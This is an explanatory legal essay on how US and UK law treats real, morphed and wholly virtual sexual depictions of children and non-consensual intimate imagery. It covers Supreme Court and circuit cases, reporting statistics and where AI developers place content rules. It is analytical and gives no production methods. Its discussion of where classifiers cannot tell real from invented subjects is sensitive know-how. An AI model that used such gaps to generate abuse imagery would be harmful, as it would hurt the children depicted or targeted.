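# Real and Synthetic Subjects in Law, and the Rules for What AI Models May Not Produce

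## Real, altered and invented subjects, and why the difference matters for a model

Many countries ban certain sexual images outright, and many of these bans depend on who appears in the image. The two most relevant kinds are child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). CSAM depicts the sexual abuse of a child, usually meaning anyone under eighteen; statutes in the United States still call it "child pornography". NCII is intimate imagery of a real adult made or shared without their consent. Both terms cover AI-generated images as well as photographs. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) explains that NCII requires a real and identifiable person, while some definitions of CSAM include entirely fictional children.

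This makes rules for an AI model difficult to write. Police can investigate whether the person in a picture exists by interviewing people or finding the original photograph, but a company that runs an image or text generator has only the output and the conversation that led to it. A realistic face with no name attached may belong to nobody or to someone the user knows.

Even investigators struggle to tell whether an image shows a real person. Mai and colleagues describe a case in which someone has an AI-generated intimate image where possessing non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is illegal, and nobody can tell whether its subject is fictional. If the subject is fictional, there is no offence. Existing guidance does not specify how close a likeness must be before a person counts as identifiable, or which features other than the face may count. A developer has to decide automatically whether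 the subject is real, within seconds and with less evidence than investigators have.

### Five kinds of depiction

It helps to place depictions on a scale:

1. A real depiction is a recording of something that happened to an actual person.
2. A morphed image shows a real, identifiable person whom someone has altered into a sexual scene that never took place.
3. A photorealistic invented subject looks like a person in a photograph, but does not exist and has no identifiable model.
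4. A drawn or animated subject is an invented person in a cartoon, illustration or animation that no viewer would take for a photograph.
5. Written fiction describes an invented person in words alone.

The term "wholly virtual depiction" covers photorealistic invented subjects and everything after them on the scale. Broadly, the connection to an actual victim weakens further along the scale, and a ban becomes harder to justify. Countries disagree about where the ban should stop.

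The scale mixes whether the subject exists with what the picture looks like. Some classifications use appearance alone. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026), a study of German law, sorts images into authentic, realistic, photorealistic and artistic ones. Its realistic group includes both manipulated pictures of real people and fully synthetic pictures. UK law also relies heavily on appearance. According to *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds such material and works to have it removed, the law treats an AI image like a photograph if nobody could distinguish it from one. Cartoon-style images fall under a separate offence.

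A generator cannot produce a real depiction in the strict sense, because it doesn't record an event as a camera does. It computes a new picture or text from patterns in its training data and from what the user supplies. Its output is a morphed image if it shows a real person's likeness, and a wholly virtual depiction if it does not. The one exception is memorisation, where a model reproduces a training image almost exactly. Mai and colleagues cite research that found 109 near copies among 350,000 of the most-duplicated training examples, or about three in ten thousand. Such copies are rare, but for practical purposes a near copy of a recording is hard to distinguish from the recording itself.

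Training data can contain real depictions of abuse. Developers gather billions of images from the public web, and Amazon, in its transparency report for 2025, confirmed 4,376 items of CSAM in web data that it scanned and cleaned before training. This is one reason child-protection groups object to calling images of invented subjects "victimless". IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that synthetic imagery often draws on real children, either directly in the picture or indirectly through the training data. The indirect link is a serious moral objection, but it is hard to apply under a law that requires an identifiable child, because nobody can identify that child in the output.

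An image's appearance also no longer shows how it was made. IWF analysts used to recognise AI images by their overly polished finish, but in 2025 they found that this no longer worked because many now looked grainy, badly lit and ordinary.

### The acts that the law separates

Laws that ban an image usually ban particular acts involving it. Mai and colleagues distinguish five: creating the content, possessing it, distributing it, creating or providing a tool or service that produces it, and creating or providing materials that teach others to produce it. They also check whether a jurisdiction allows approved organisations to test whether AI systems can produce such content. The table gives their findings for AI-generated material in England and Wales and under US federal law. US state laws vary.

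| Act | CSAM, England and Wales | CSAM, US federal | NCII, England and Wales | NCII, US federal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal | No offence |
| Possessing | Illegal | Illegal if the child is real and identifiable, or indistinguishable from a real child, or if the image is obscene | No offence | No offence |
| Distributing | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
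| Supplying a tool or service | Illegal | No offence | Illegal | No offence |
| Supplying training materials | Illegal | No offence | No offence | No offence |
| Exemption for testing | Enacted, not yet operating | None | Enacted, not yet operating | None |

The laws listed for tools differ on what makes a tool unlawful. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 in England and Wales covers programs made with the intention of producing CSAM, but not those that merely could produce it. Texas law also depends on the developer's intent. Minnesota's law on "nudification" services, which turn ordinary pictures of identifiable people into nude ones, depends instead on what the service does. General-purpose image generators face much less legal risk under an intent test, since almost any capable generator could be misused.

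Running a generator as an online service can involve several of these acts at once. The user makes a request, the company's computers create the image and send it back, and the company may keep a copy. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that under German law, the user who deliberately generates CSAM is normally the main offender. A company cannot be criminally liable in Germany, but the individuals responsible for the model can be liable for assisting the offence. Their liability may depend on the model's purpose and the quality of its content moderation, so a developer has a legal reason to care about what its own rules prohibit.

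### Where a rule can sit in an AI system

A developer can put a prohibition in its written content policy, in the model's training, or in an output classifier. Most large companies use all three, and the information available for each differs a good deal.

The content policy consists of written rules about what the model may not produce. Amazon, for instance, forbids customers from using its AI services to harm or abuse a minor. A rule can contain a legal phrase such as "identifiable person", and a human reviewer then has to find out whether it applies.

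Training offers no such opportunity. The developer removes unlawful material from the data, then trains the model to refuse certain requests. The model learns a tendency from examples, which may or may not match the line set by statute.

An output classifier is a separate model that scores what the generator produces and can block or flag it. OpenAI (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, alongside human review. A classifier can estimate a subject's apparent age or whether a picture resembles a photograph. It has no birth certificate to check the age estimate against, and without a reference image or a name, it has little basis for deciding whether the subject is real.

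The choice matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mai and colleagues note that the developers of these models can make people accept a policy before the download but cannot enforce it afterwards. The developers also cannot see what the model then produces, so most of their influence ends with training.

### The constitutional terms

US courts were deciding cases about invented subjects before image generators existed. The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge "the freedom of speech", and judges count pictures, films and fiction as speech. The amendment applies only to governments, so a private AI company may refuse lawful requests, and its policy can be much stricter than any law a legislature could pass.

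Courts let the government ban a few categories of speech because of their content. These unprotected categories include incitement, true threats, fraud, obscenity and CSAM made with real children. Outside them, a law that restricts speech because of its content must usually pass strict scrutiny, which few laws do. The government has to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than that interest requires.

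Overbreadth is the objection that a law forbids a substantial amount of protected speech along with its proper targets. Unusually, defendants may raise it even if their own material is unprotected, because the law might deter other people from lawful speech.

A facial challenge attacks a law as written. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), such a challenge led the Supreme Court to strike down a federal ban on images that merely appeared to show minors. An as-applied challenge argues only that the government may not use the law against a particular person for particular conduct. *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), from the US National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), describes a recent example, *United States v. Anderegg*, in which a federal court dismissed a charge of possessing wholly virtual material but kept the charges of producing and distributing it. The difference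 matters to a policy writer because a successful facial challenge takes the provision out of use, whereas the statute in *Anderegg* remains in force for other defendants and other facts.

Obscenity has its own definition, from *Miller v. California* (1973). Material is obscene only if all of the following are true:

- the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to the prurient interest, meaning a shameful or morbid interest in sex;
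- the work depicts sexual conduct, of a kind that the applicable law defines, in a patently offensive way;
- the work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The Miller test does not depend on whether the subject exists, so it can apply to drawings and written fiction as well as photographs. But it is poorly suited to automation. Mai and colleagues observe that the criteria require judging context, and that the image alone is not enough to determine the answer. Community standards vary from place to place. A jury must also consider the work "as a whole", but a generator often produces a single picture or a few paragraphs with no larger work around them.

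### How much material there is

Two organisations supply most of the figures in public debate. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, to which US companies must report CSAM once they become aware of it. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a total of 21.3 million reports of all kinds for that year. Each report is a notification that something may be wrong, and can contain many files or none.

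False positives can inflate the count of AI-related reports. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts 4,700 reports with some link to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than 400,000 in 2025. An earlier version put the 2025 figure at 1.5 million. Amazon had filed 1.1 million of those reports from automated matches in its scan of web data for model training. Amazon (2026) told the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee that human review had found 99.60% of the matches to be false positives, and that it had retracted 1,093,671 reports.

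The reporting form has one checkbox for "Generative AI". Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how press coverage misread 485,000 reports with that box checked, all from the first half of 2025, as a surge in AI-generated images. Amazon had filed 380,000 of those reports and said that none of them involved AI-generated material.

The revised total still combines very different kinds of report. More than 200,000 of the 2025 reports contain too little information to show how AI was involved. About 145,000 concern people who used AI to engage with or alter an existing CSAM file, and 30,000 concern attempts to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a written request. Some 12,000 relate to training data and 3,000 to other uses, such as exploitation through chat. Only about 7,000 are categorised as involving users who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM, though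 some of the alteration reports may also involve finished images. NCMEC's count of files is more useful for judging output. Its staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025, while the companies that submitted files had flagged just over 11,000 as AI-generated.

The IWF counts items its analysts have examined and judged against UK law. In 2025 it found 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse, and another 82 that were criminal but not photographic in style. The best-known statistic from that year, a 26,385% rise in AI-generated videos, is correct but reflects an increase from 13 videos in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. According to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), images and videos together rose by 14%, so still images must have fallen by about a third, from roughly 7,000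 to 4,586. Those 4,586 made up 1% of all the abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025. The IWF cautions that its totals depend partly on where its analysts look.

The number of still images has since risen again. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (bdnews24.com, 2026) reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 between January and June, 40% more than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the 2025 figure used in this comparison as 4,512, slightly below the number in the IWF's annual data. The six-month count is also close to the total for 2024. Many more images may go uncounted. NAAG cites an estimate that users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 23,000 sexualised images of children in eleven days around New Year 2026.

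None of these totals separates morphed images from photorealistic invented subjects, although US law treats the two very differently. The IWF sorts by appearance, and NCMEC sorts by the role AI played. The closest thing to a count of morphed images is the number of reports from children who believed someone had faked a sexual image of them. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* records 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. These reports cover every kind of image editing, with or without AI.

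## How the US Supreme Court tied the ban to a real child

In the United States, the legal distinction between real and invented children comes mostly from five Supreme Court decisions issued between 1969 and 2008. The federal statutes are easier to understand once you know these decisions, because Congress wrote much of their current wording in 2003 to meet objections the Court had raised.

### Obscene material at home

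The earliest case, *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), did not involve children. Police searching Robert Stanley's home for evidence of illegal bookmaking found three reels of film, and Georgia prosecuted him for possessing obscene material. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction, holding that a state may punish people for selling obscene material but not for merely having it at home.

Georgia's main argument was that obscenity would poison viewers' minds. The Court answered that a state "cannot constitutionally premise legislation on the desirability of controlling a person's private thoughts", a sentence it repeated in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990). The Court also rejected Georgia's argument that it had to ban possession to stop distribution. In a footnote, however, the justices acknowledged that a state might have compelling reasons to ban possession of other kinds of material.

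A federal appeals court applied *Stanley* to the possession charge in *Anderegg* as recently as 2026, according to a summary by the legal website law.co.

### Five reasons for a separate category

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Court considered for the first time a law aimed only at sexual depictions of children. Paul Ferber, a Manhattan bookshop owner, had sold two films to an undercover police officer. New York charged him with two kinds of offence, only one of which required the films to be obscene. The jury acquitted him of the obscenity offence but convicted him of the other. The Court therefore had to decide whether a state could ban sexual depictions of children even if they were not obscene.

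All nine justices agreed that New York could punish Ferber. Justice White's majority opinion gave five reasons:

1. States have a compelling interest in protecting children, and legislatures had good grounds for concluding that using children in pornography harms their physical and mental health.
2. Distribution is "intrinsically related" to the abuse. The film is a permanent record, so its circulation adds to the child's injury, and a state cannot control production without closing the distribution network.
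3. Advertising and sales provide a financial motive for production, which is a crime throughout the country.
4. The material has very little value. If a serious work needs such a scene, the producer can cast an adult who looks younger, or simulate it.
5. Earlier decisions had already placed whole classes of speech outside the First Amendment because their harm so clearly outweighed their value.

The first three reasons depend on a child having taken part. The fourth relies on the existence of lawful substitutes that use no child, although it sounds like a judgement about content. The fifth also concerns production, since White justified the new category by the material's effect on "the welfare of children engaged in its production".

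White also rejected the *Miller* obscenity test as the standard for child pornography because none of its three parts considers whether anyone was hurt in making the work. A film with serious artistic merit could still record a child's abuse. Prosecutors who bring a case under *Ferber* therefore do not have to show that the material appeals to a prurient interest or is patently offensive, and a jury need not consider the work as a whole.

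The Court dropped those safeguards but limited the category. The law must define the forbidden conduct, apply only to visual depictions of children below a stated age, and require some degree of knowledge by the defendant (scienter). Descriptions and other depictions that do not reproduce a live performance remain protected unless they are obscene. That protection covers drawings and written fiction and, on its terms, photorealistic images of an invented subject, although few people in 1982 could have made them.

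Some states already defined children partly by apparent age. According to a footnote in *Ferber*, Indiana defined a child as a person who "is or appears to be" under sixteen, while Illinois and Nebraska included people who appeared prepubescent. The Court did not rule on these definitions. A rule about how old a real person looks is also narrower than a rule about someone who does not exist.

Part of the reasoning in *Ferber* concerns the circulation of recordings more than their production. White cited a child's interest in keeping personal matters private, and the distress of growing up knowing that a recording was being passed around. The argument for banning morphed images starts from this reasoning, because a child whose face appears in one may suffer in much the same way, though nobody abused the child to make it.

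### Why the home did not protect real CSAM

*Ferber* concerned selling the material and left open whether *Stanley* protected someone who merely kept it at home. The Court took up that question in *Osborne*. Police in Columbus, Ohio, had found four sexually explicit photographs of a minor in Clyde Osborne's house, and a court had sentenced him to six months in prison.

The justices held, by six votes to three, that Ohio could ban possession. They distinguished *Stanley* by the state's purpose. Georgia had tried to protect the viewer's mind, whereas Ohio was trying to protect the children in the photographs by reducing demand for new ones. Ohio said the market had gone underground since *Ferber*, which made it very hard to stop by pursuing only producers and sellers, and the Court noted that nineteen states had banned possession. A ban also gave owners a reason to destroy photographs that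 would otherwise go on hurting the people in them.

A law-journal comment on *Osborne v. Ohio* described commentators "scrambling" to work out whether anything remained of *Stanley*. Under the Court's reasoning, much of *Stanley* remained, because most of Ohio's interests applied only to material with an actual victim.

The Court also cited evidence that abusers showed such pictures to other children to persuade them to take part in sexual activity. This was the only reason that did not depend on a real child appearing in the picture, since a picture of an invented child could serve that purpose equally well. If this reason had been enough by itself, *Osborne* would have supported a ban on possessing wholly virtual material, and the government made that argument twelve years later.

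The US Supreme Court overturned Osborne's conviction and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jury that it had to find lewdness. Depictions of nudity alone are protected speech, and Ohio's highest court had kept the statute constitutional by limiting it to lewd exhibition or a graphic focus on the genitals. US law therefore does not treat every image of an unclothed child as CSAM, so medical images and family photographs can be lawful.

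### The 1996 law and the government's four arguments

The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 extended the federal definition of child pornography beyond real depictions to include morphed images of identifiable children, any image that "appears to be" of a minor, and any sexually explicit image promoted in a way that "conveys the impression" of showing a minor. A trade association for the adult film industry and several others challenged the last two additions. Four federal appeals courts had upheld the law and one had struck it down by the time *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* reached the Supreme Court.

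Justice Kennedy's majority opinion began with the breadth of the phrase "appears to be". Read literally, it covered a Renaissance painting of a mythological scene and a Hollywood film in which an adult actor played a teenager. Kennedy mentioned *Romeo and Juliet*, *Traffic* and *American Beauty* as works on the themes the law touched. A single explicit scene could expose a film's owner to prosecution whatever the film's merit, so the law lacked the safeguards of *Miller*. It also lacked the justification of *Ferber*, because it banned speech that "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". The Court in *Ferber* had said that child pornography rarely has value, but Kennedy pointed out that it had also recommended young-looking adults and simulation as lawful alternatives, which Congress had now banned.

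The government offered four further arguments, all of which would apply to an AI-generated image today.

The government argued that abusers might use virtual images to groom children. Kennedy replied that they might equally use cartoons, video games or candy, which nobody would ban for that reason. A state can punish the adult who approaches the child, but it cannot deny all adults access to speech to keep it from some people. *Osborne* did not support the government's argument, because the Court had based that decision on the children in the photographs and had not said that the risk of grooming would be enough without them.

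The government also argued that virtual images whet abusers' appetites and encourage them to commit crimes. Kennedy quoted *Stanley* on private thoughts and held that speech's tendency to encourage unlawful acts is not enough reason to ban it. He called the link between the images and later abuse "contingent and indirect". That conclusion rests partly on the evidence and partly on a rule about how direct a harm must be, so better statistics on offending might not change the result.

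The market argument was that virtual and real images are traded together, so allowing one sustains demand for the other. Kennedy called this "somewhat implausible" and suggested the opposite, that few producers would risk prison for abusing children if computer-made pictures would do. This has not happened so far. AI-generated images were still a tiny share of the abuse images that the Internet Watch Foundation recorded in 2025, long after generators had become cheap. But that low share doesn't show that synthetic images increase the trade in real ones. Kennedy also gave a reason that doesn't depend on a prediction. In *Ferber*, removing the profit deterred a crime committed during production, and producing a wholly virtual image involves no such crime.

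The last argument was that if experts cannot distinguish real images from computer-made ones, defendants can claim that their collections are synthetic. The U.S. Department of Justice's brief in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* also cited Congress's finding that computers could alter a recording of real abuse until nobody could tell whether a child had been involved. Kennedy said that banning lawful speech to catch unlawful speech "turns the First Amendment upside down", and that protected speech "does not become unprotected merely because it resembles" unlawful speech.

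The government replied that the law only shifted the burden of proof, because it contained an affirmative defence, which the accused has to raise and prove. Kennedy objected that the defence in the 1996 law was not available to people charged with possession. It also covered only productions that used adult actors, so it could not help someone who proved that a computer had made the whole image. Kennedy doubted that a government could make defendants prove their speech lawful at all, since a person who merely owns a picture may have no way to find out who is in it, but the Court did not decide that question.

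The Court also struck down the "conveys the impression" provision, this time with Justice O'Connor's agreement. Under it, once anyone had marketed a film as showing minors, every later owner could be prosecuted, even one who knew the label was false.

A Cato Institute review said the decision confirmed the traditional view that CSAM is illegal because making it involves abusing actual children. Liu (2007) thought the decision was inconsistent with earlier cases and placed a heavy burden on prosecutors. The two assessments are compatible, since a rule that depends on a real child always requires someone to prove that the child is real.

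### What the 2002 decision left open

*Free Speech Coalition* left the ban on morphed images in place, although summaries often say it legalised them. Kennedy wrote of the ban, "Respondents do not challenge this provision, and we do not consider it." His comments slightly favoured the ban, since he added that morphed images affect actual children, which makes them more like the films in *Ferber* than wholly virtual images are. Lower courts have mostly upheld the ban since then, although the legal scholar Hessick has proposed a constitutional definition of child pornography that would prevent prosecution in many morphing cases.

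The justices also disagreed about what should happen when technology improved. Justice Thomas voted to strike the law down, but he thought the government's best argument was that defendants could escape conviction by claiming that real images were computer-generated. At the time, prosecutors could not name anyone who had been acquitted that way. Thomas wrote that if this defence ever made it impossible to enforce the law against real CSAM, Congress should be free to regulate virtual images, provided that it included an adequate affirmative defence or some other narrow limit.

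Justice O'Connor, citing the computer-animated film *Final Fantasy*, thought the government's concern was already reasonable and that Congress did not have to wait for the harm. She would have read "appears to be" as "virtually indistinguishable from", so that the ban applied to photorealistic images of invented children but not to cartoons or statues. She would have upheld the ban for wholly virtual images and struck it down for images of adults who looked young. The challengers had not produced an example of a wholly computer-generated work that was both covered by the ban and of serious value.

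Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Scalia agreed with that part of O'Connor's opinion, and would have upheld the whole statute. Rehnquist noted that *Traffic* and *American Beauty* were both made, and won Academy Awards, while the 1996 law was in force, which suggested that film-makers feared it less than the majority supposed. Counting Thomas, four of the nine justices were willing to accept some ban on photorealistic invented subjects, then or later.

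The technology has now moved well past *Final Fantasy*, but Thomas's condition was that enforcement had become impossible. Investigators can still match a file to a known victim or find the original recording. Whether the condition is met will depend on how often they succeed.

### Congress's reply as a decision tree

Congress responded in 2003 by passing the PROTECT Act. The main definitions are in section 2256 of the federal criminal code (Title 18 of the United States Code). Section 2252A lists most of the related offences, and section 1466A covers obscene depictions. An image can meet several of the definitions at once. The questions below run from the closest connection with a real child to the weakest.

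1. Is there a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct? Stored data counts if a computer can convert it into an image. Text does not count, so only the general obscenity laws can apply to written fiction.
2. Did making it involve an actual minor engaging in that conduct? If so, it is CSAM under section 2256(8)(A). This is the category from *Ferber*.
3. Did someone create, adapt or modify it so that an identifiable minor appears to engage in the conduct? If so, it is CSAM under section 2256(8)(C), the provision on morphed images.
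4. Is it a digital or computer-generated image that is indistinguishable from one of an actual minor engaging in the conduct? If so, it is CSAM under section 2256(8)(B), but a defendant who proves that nobody used an actual minor to produce it has a defence to most charges.
5. Is it obscene? If so, section 1466A can apply, whether or not the child exists and even if the image is a drawing.

If the answers to questions 2 to 5 are all no, the image itself falls outside these definitions, subject to a qualification about one branch of section 1466A. A person may still commit an offence by what they say about the image.

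An "identifiable minor" is a person who was under eighteen when someone made or altered the image, or whose picture as a minor was used to make or alter it. The person must also be recognisable as an actual person by their face, likeness or another distinguishing characteristic, such as a unique birthmark, but prosecutors do not have to prove who the person is. The definition therefore covers an adult if someone alters a photograph from their childhood, but it does not seem to cover an adult if someone makes them look like a child using only photographs taken in adulthood.

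It also matters whether the child remains recognisable, and people who discuss "morphed images" in US law do not always mean the same thing. Liu uses "morphed" for images made by altering photographs of actual children into an *unidentifiable* minor, which is almost the reverse of the statutory category. Such an image would fall outside (C) and have to be judged under (B) or section 1466A, unless the original photograph was itself a recording of abuse.

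Congress defined "indistinguishable" with O'Connor's phrase, "virtually indistinguishable", and added that an ordinary person viewing the image would conclude that it showed an actual minor engaged in the conduct. The challengers in 2002 had complained that O'Connor's wording did not specify whose perspective counted, and the new definition specifies the ordinary viewer's. It expressly excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. Congress also wrote a narrower definition of sexually explicit conduct for (B), under which suggestive simulation is less likely to qualify.

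The defence in section 2252A(c) closes the two gaps that Kennedy identified. It now applies to possession, and a defendant can prove either that every person in the material was an adult at the time or that nobody used an actual minor to produce it. Defendants charged under (C) cannot use the second ground, even if the sexual scene never took place. Defendants must give notice before trial, normally at least fourteen days ahead, and disclose any expert evidence they plan to use.

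In practice, (B) is more a rule about who has to prove that photorealistic children are invented than a ban on depicting them. The operator of an image generator might be able to prove this from its logs, but someone who downloaded the same file from a stranger probably could not, and that unfairness worried Kennedy. It also isn't obvious whether an AI model trained on photographs of children has "used" those children to produce an image. Neither *Free Speech Coalition* nor the Court's later decision in *Williams* settled whether this rule about proof is constitutional.

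Congress also dealt with grooming directly. Section 2252A(a)(6) makes it a crime to try to persuade a child to do something illegal by sending the child an image that is, or appears to be, of a minor in sexually explicit conduct. The provision keeps the old "appears to be" wording but applies it to a harmful act that Kennedy had said a government could punish.

Section 1466A relies on obscenity law instead. It covers visual depictions of any kind and expressly says that the minor need not exist. One branch requires a depiction of a minor in sexually explicit conduct that is obscene. The other covers a shorter list of acts and requires only that the image lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value, which is one of the three parts of the *Miller* test. That branch is more open to constitutional challenge because it could apply to images that are neither obscene nor made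 with a child. The penalties match those for CSAM, with five to twenty years in prison for a first offender who distributes the material. The section also punishes possession, which conflicts with *Stanley* when the material is kept at home.

### Offers and requests

Section 2252A(a)(3)(B), part of the PROTECT Act, forbids advertising, promoting, presenting, distributing or soliciting material in a way that reflects the belief, or is intended to make someone else believe, that it shows an actual minor in sexually explicit conduct. It also applies to obscene depictions of minors, real or invented.

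The Supreme Court upheld this provision by seven votes to two in *United States v. Williams* (2008). Michael Williams had offered to trade explicit pictures of a young child with an undercover agent in an internet chat room. Justice Scalia's majority opinion held that the First Amendment does not protect offers to engage in illegal transactions, even if the transaction could not have taken place. Someone can be guilty of offering to sell illegal drugs without having any, and Scalia applied the same principle to images.

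The results look odd if one thinks only about the image:

| What the speaker has | What the speaker believes or claims | Offence under this provision? |
|---|---|---|
| A real depiction | It shows a real child | Yes |
| A wholly virtual image | It shows a real child | Yes |
| Nothing at all | It shows a real child | Yes |
| A wholly virtual image that is not obscene | The child is invented | No |
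| A wholly virtual image that is obscene | The child is invented | Yes, as obscenity |

The second and fourth rows can involve the same file, so a classifier that examines only the picture cannot tell the two cases apart, though one that also reads the caption and the conversation might be able to.

Scalia explained why this law survived when the "conveys the impression" provision had not. The old provision punished later owners for how someone else had marketed the material, while the new one punishes only the person who makes the offer or request. That person must either believe the material is child pornography and express that belief in a way a reasonable listener would recognise, or intend to convince the listener that it is. The appeals court had imagined a grandparent being prosecuted for an email titled "Good pics of kids in bed", with photographs of toddlers in pyjamas attached.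 Scalia thought no reasonable jury could convict on those facts.

Justice Souter, joined by Justice Ginsburg, objected that this would undo much of *Free Speech Coalition*. A prosecutor who could not prove that an image showed a real child could instead charge the defendant with offering it, and so punish trade in images that were themselves lawful. Scalia responded that people could still trade wholly virtual images that were not obscene, as long as they offered and sought them as virtual.

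## Altered images of real children

The Supreme Court's decisions on real depictions and on wholly virtual ones do not settle the status of morphed images. A morphed image shows a recognisable real child and can hurt that child, but it does not record the child's abuse, because the child took no part in the scene. In *Ferber* the Court relied on both the abuse during production and the injury from circulation, and it did not need to decide whether the injury from circulation would be enough on its own. Lower courts have had to decide this, because section 2256(8)(C), the federal provision on morphed images, remains in force.

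In most of the cases, someone has combined an ordinary photograph of a child with sexual imagery of adults. The federal appeals courts, known as circuits, disagree about whether the First Amendment protects the result. The disagreement has seldom helped defendants. In all five leading federal decisions, the person who made or received the image lost the constitutional argument, though not always for the same reason.

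### Harm to reputation and feelings

Three circuits hold that the First Amendment does not protect a morphed image of an identifiable child at all. The first was the Second Circuit, in *US v. Hotaling* (2011). John Hotaling had made six images using the faces of real girls, and he argued that no minor had been harmed. JJIE, a youth-justice news site, reported that there was no evidence he had distributed the images, but according to a case summary, Midpage's *United States v. Hotaling*, he had labelled them with the girls' names and with web addresses, as if he meant to. The court held that the images implicated the interests of actual minors because the girls were identifiable, which put their reputations at risk.

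Dean Boland, the defendant in *Doe v. Boland* (2012), had better motives. A lawyer and technology expert, he wanted to help people accused of possessing CSAM. He altered stock photographs of two girls, aged five and six, to show courts that a defendant might not be able to tell a fabricated image from a real one. The girls' parents sued him under a federal law that sets damages of at least $150,000 for each victim. Judge Sutton, writing for the Sixth Circuit, upheld a total award of $300,000. The ABA Journal's *6th Circuit* quotes his acceptance that Boland "intended to help criminal defendants, not harm innocent children", but Sutton held that Boland had still harmed the girls. In an earlier appeal, the same court had refused to read an exception for expert witnesses into the law.

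The Sixth Circuit compared the injury to defamation, which also harms a person by portraying them falsely. It added that morphed images have little expressive value and that banning them does not threaten works like *Romeo and Juliet*, because a filmmaker can tell that story without attaching a real child's face to a sexual scene.

*United States v. Stevens* (2010), a Supreme Court case about videos of animal cruelty, weakens the point about expressive value. The Court refused to treat such videos as a new category of unprotected speech, and said that courts cannot remove protection through "a simple cost-benefit analysis". It described *Ferber* as a special case, in which the market for the material was "intrinsically related" to the abuse of children. Defendants have since argued that the *Ferber* category cannot include an image if nobody abused a child to make it. Neither *Hotaling* nor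 *Boland* addressed this argument, although both came after *Stevens*.

The Fifth Circuit considered the effect of *Stevens* in *United States of America v. Clifford Laverne Mecham, Jr*. A repair technician had found thousands of morphed images on Mecham's computer, and the police recovered more than 30,000 files, all using his grandchildren's faces. Prosecutors charged him only with possession. Judge Costa (2020) conceded that the argument from low value might not carry much weight after *Stevens*. But the one paragraph about child pornography in *Stevens* did not mention harm to children's reputations or feelings, and the Court had no reason to mention it in a case about animals. Costa thought a lower court should not treat that paragraph as overruling two decades of decisions, from *Ferber* to *Free Speech Coalition*, that had cited those harms.

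Costa also considered how Mecham's reading of *Stevens* would affect the law on real depictions. The federal definition includes lascivious exhibition of a minor's genitals, and courts have upheld convictions for hidden-camera images of children who did nothing sexual and did not know they were being recorded. The New York statute in *Ferber* covered lewd exhibition too. If the First Amendment protected every image that does not depict a crime of abuse, many of these prosecutions would also fail. This is a strong reply to the broad reading of *Stevens*, but it does not quite settle the matter, because a hidden camera still captures the child's own body and a morphed image usually does not.

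### The Eighth Circuit's narrower route

The Eighth Circuit first considered the provision in *United States of America v. Dale Robert Bach* (Murphy, 2005), which concerned an image that placed the face of a well-known child entertainer on a sexual photograph of another real boy. The court upheld Bach's conviction for receiving the image. It reasoned that the original photograph recorded a crime against the unnamed boy, and that the altered one created a "lasting record" of the entertainer that victimised him whenever anyone displayed it.

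Murphy cautioned that applying section 2256(8)(C) to other images might violate the First Amendment. In a separate opinion, Judge Heaney thought Bach might well have won if he had brought a facial challenge instead of an as-applied one.

In 2014 the court considered an image that combined a child's face with a picture of two adults' bodies. The face was that of Jeffrey Anderson's eleven-year-old half-sister, and he had sent her the image over Facebook. Judge Colloton (2014), in *United States of America v. Jeffrey A. Anderson*, read *Stevens* as explaining that CSAM is unprotected because producing it involves sexually abusing a child. Nobody had sexually abused a child to make Anderson's image, so the court declined to put it in the unprotected category.

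Anderson still lost because the law survived strict scrutiny. Colloton held that the government has a compelling interest in protecting children from this kind of harm. Anderson compared it to the indirect harms that the Supreme Court had found insufficient in *Free Speech Coalition*, such as the chance that a viewer might later commit a crime. Colloton replied that a morphed image harms an identifiable child directly, whether or not anyone acts on it. He also found no less restrictive way to protect the girl than to prohibit Anderson from sending the image. Anderson had argued that the bodies were clearly adult and that he had sent the image privately, but neither fact changed the result.

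### What depends on the choice of route

Under the majority view, a court only has to decide whether the image meets the definition. If it does, the First Amendment offers no defence, regardless of how much harm that image did. In the Eighth Circuit, the government must justify applying the law to the defendant's conduct. This is easy when the defendant sent the image to the child in it, but much harder when the defendant made the image and kept it.

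In Mecham's case, the government argued as a fallback that his prosecution would survive strict scrutiny even if the First Amendment protected the images. Mecham replied that punishing mere possession, unlike punishing distribution, is not narrowly tailored to the government's interest in preventing damage to reputations. The Fifth Circuit did not need to decide this because it held that the First Amendment did not protect the images. *Stanley* bars states from punishing people for keeping obscenity at home, even though obscenity is also unprotected. In a footnote, Costa left open whether someone charged only with privately possessing morphed images could rely on *Stanley*, because Mecham had not relied on it. The Supreme Court declined to hear *Hotaling*, *Boland* and *Mecham*.

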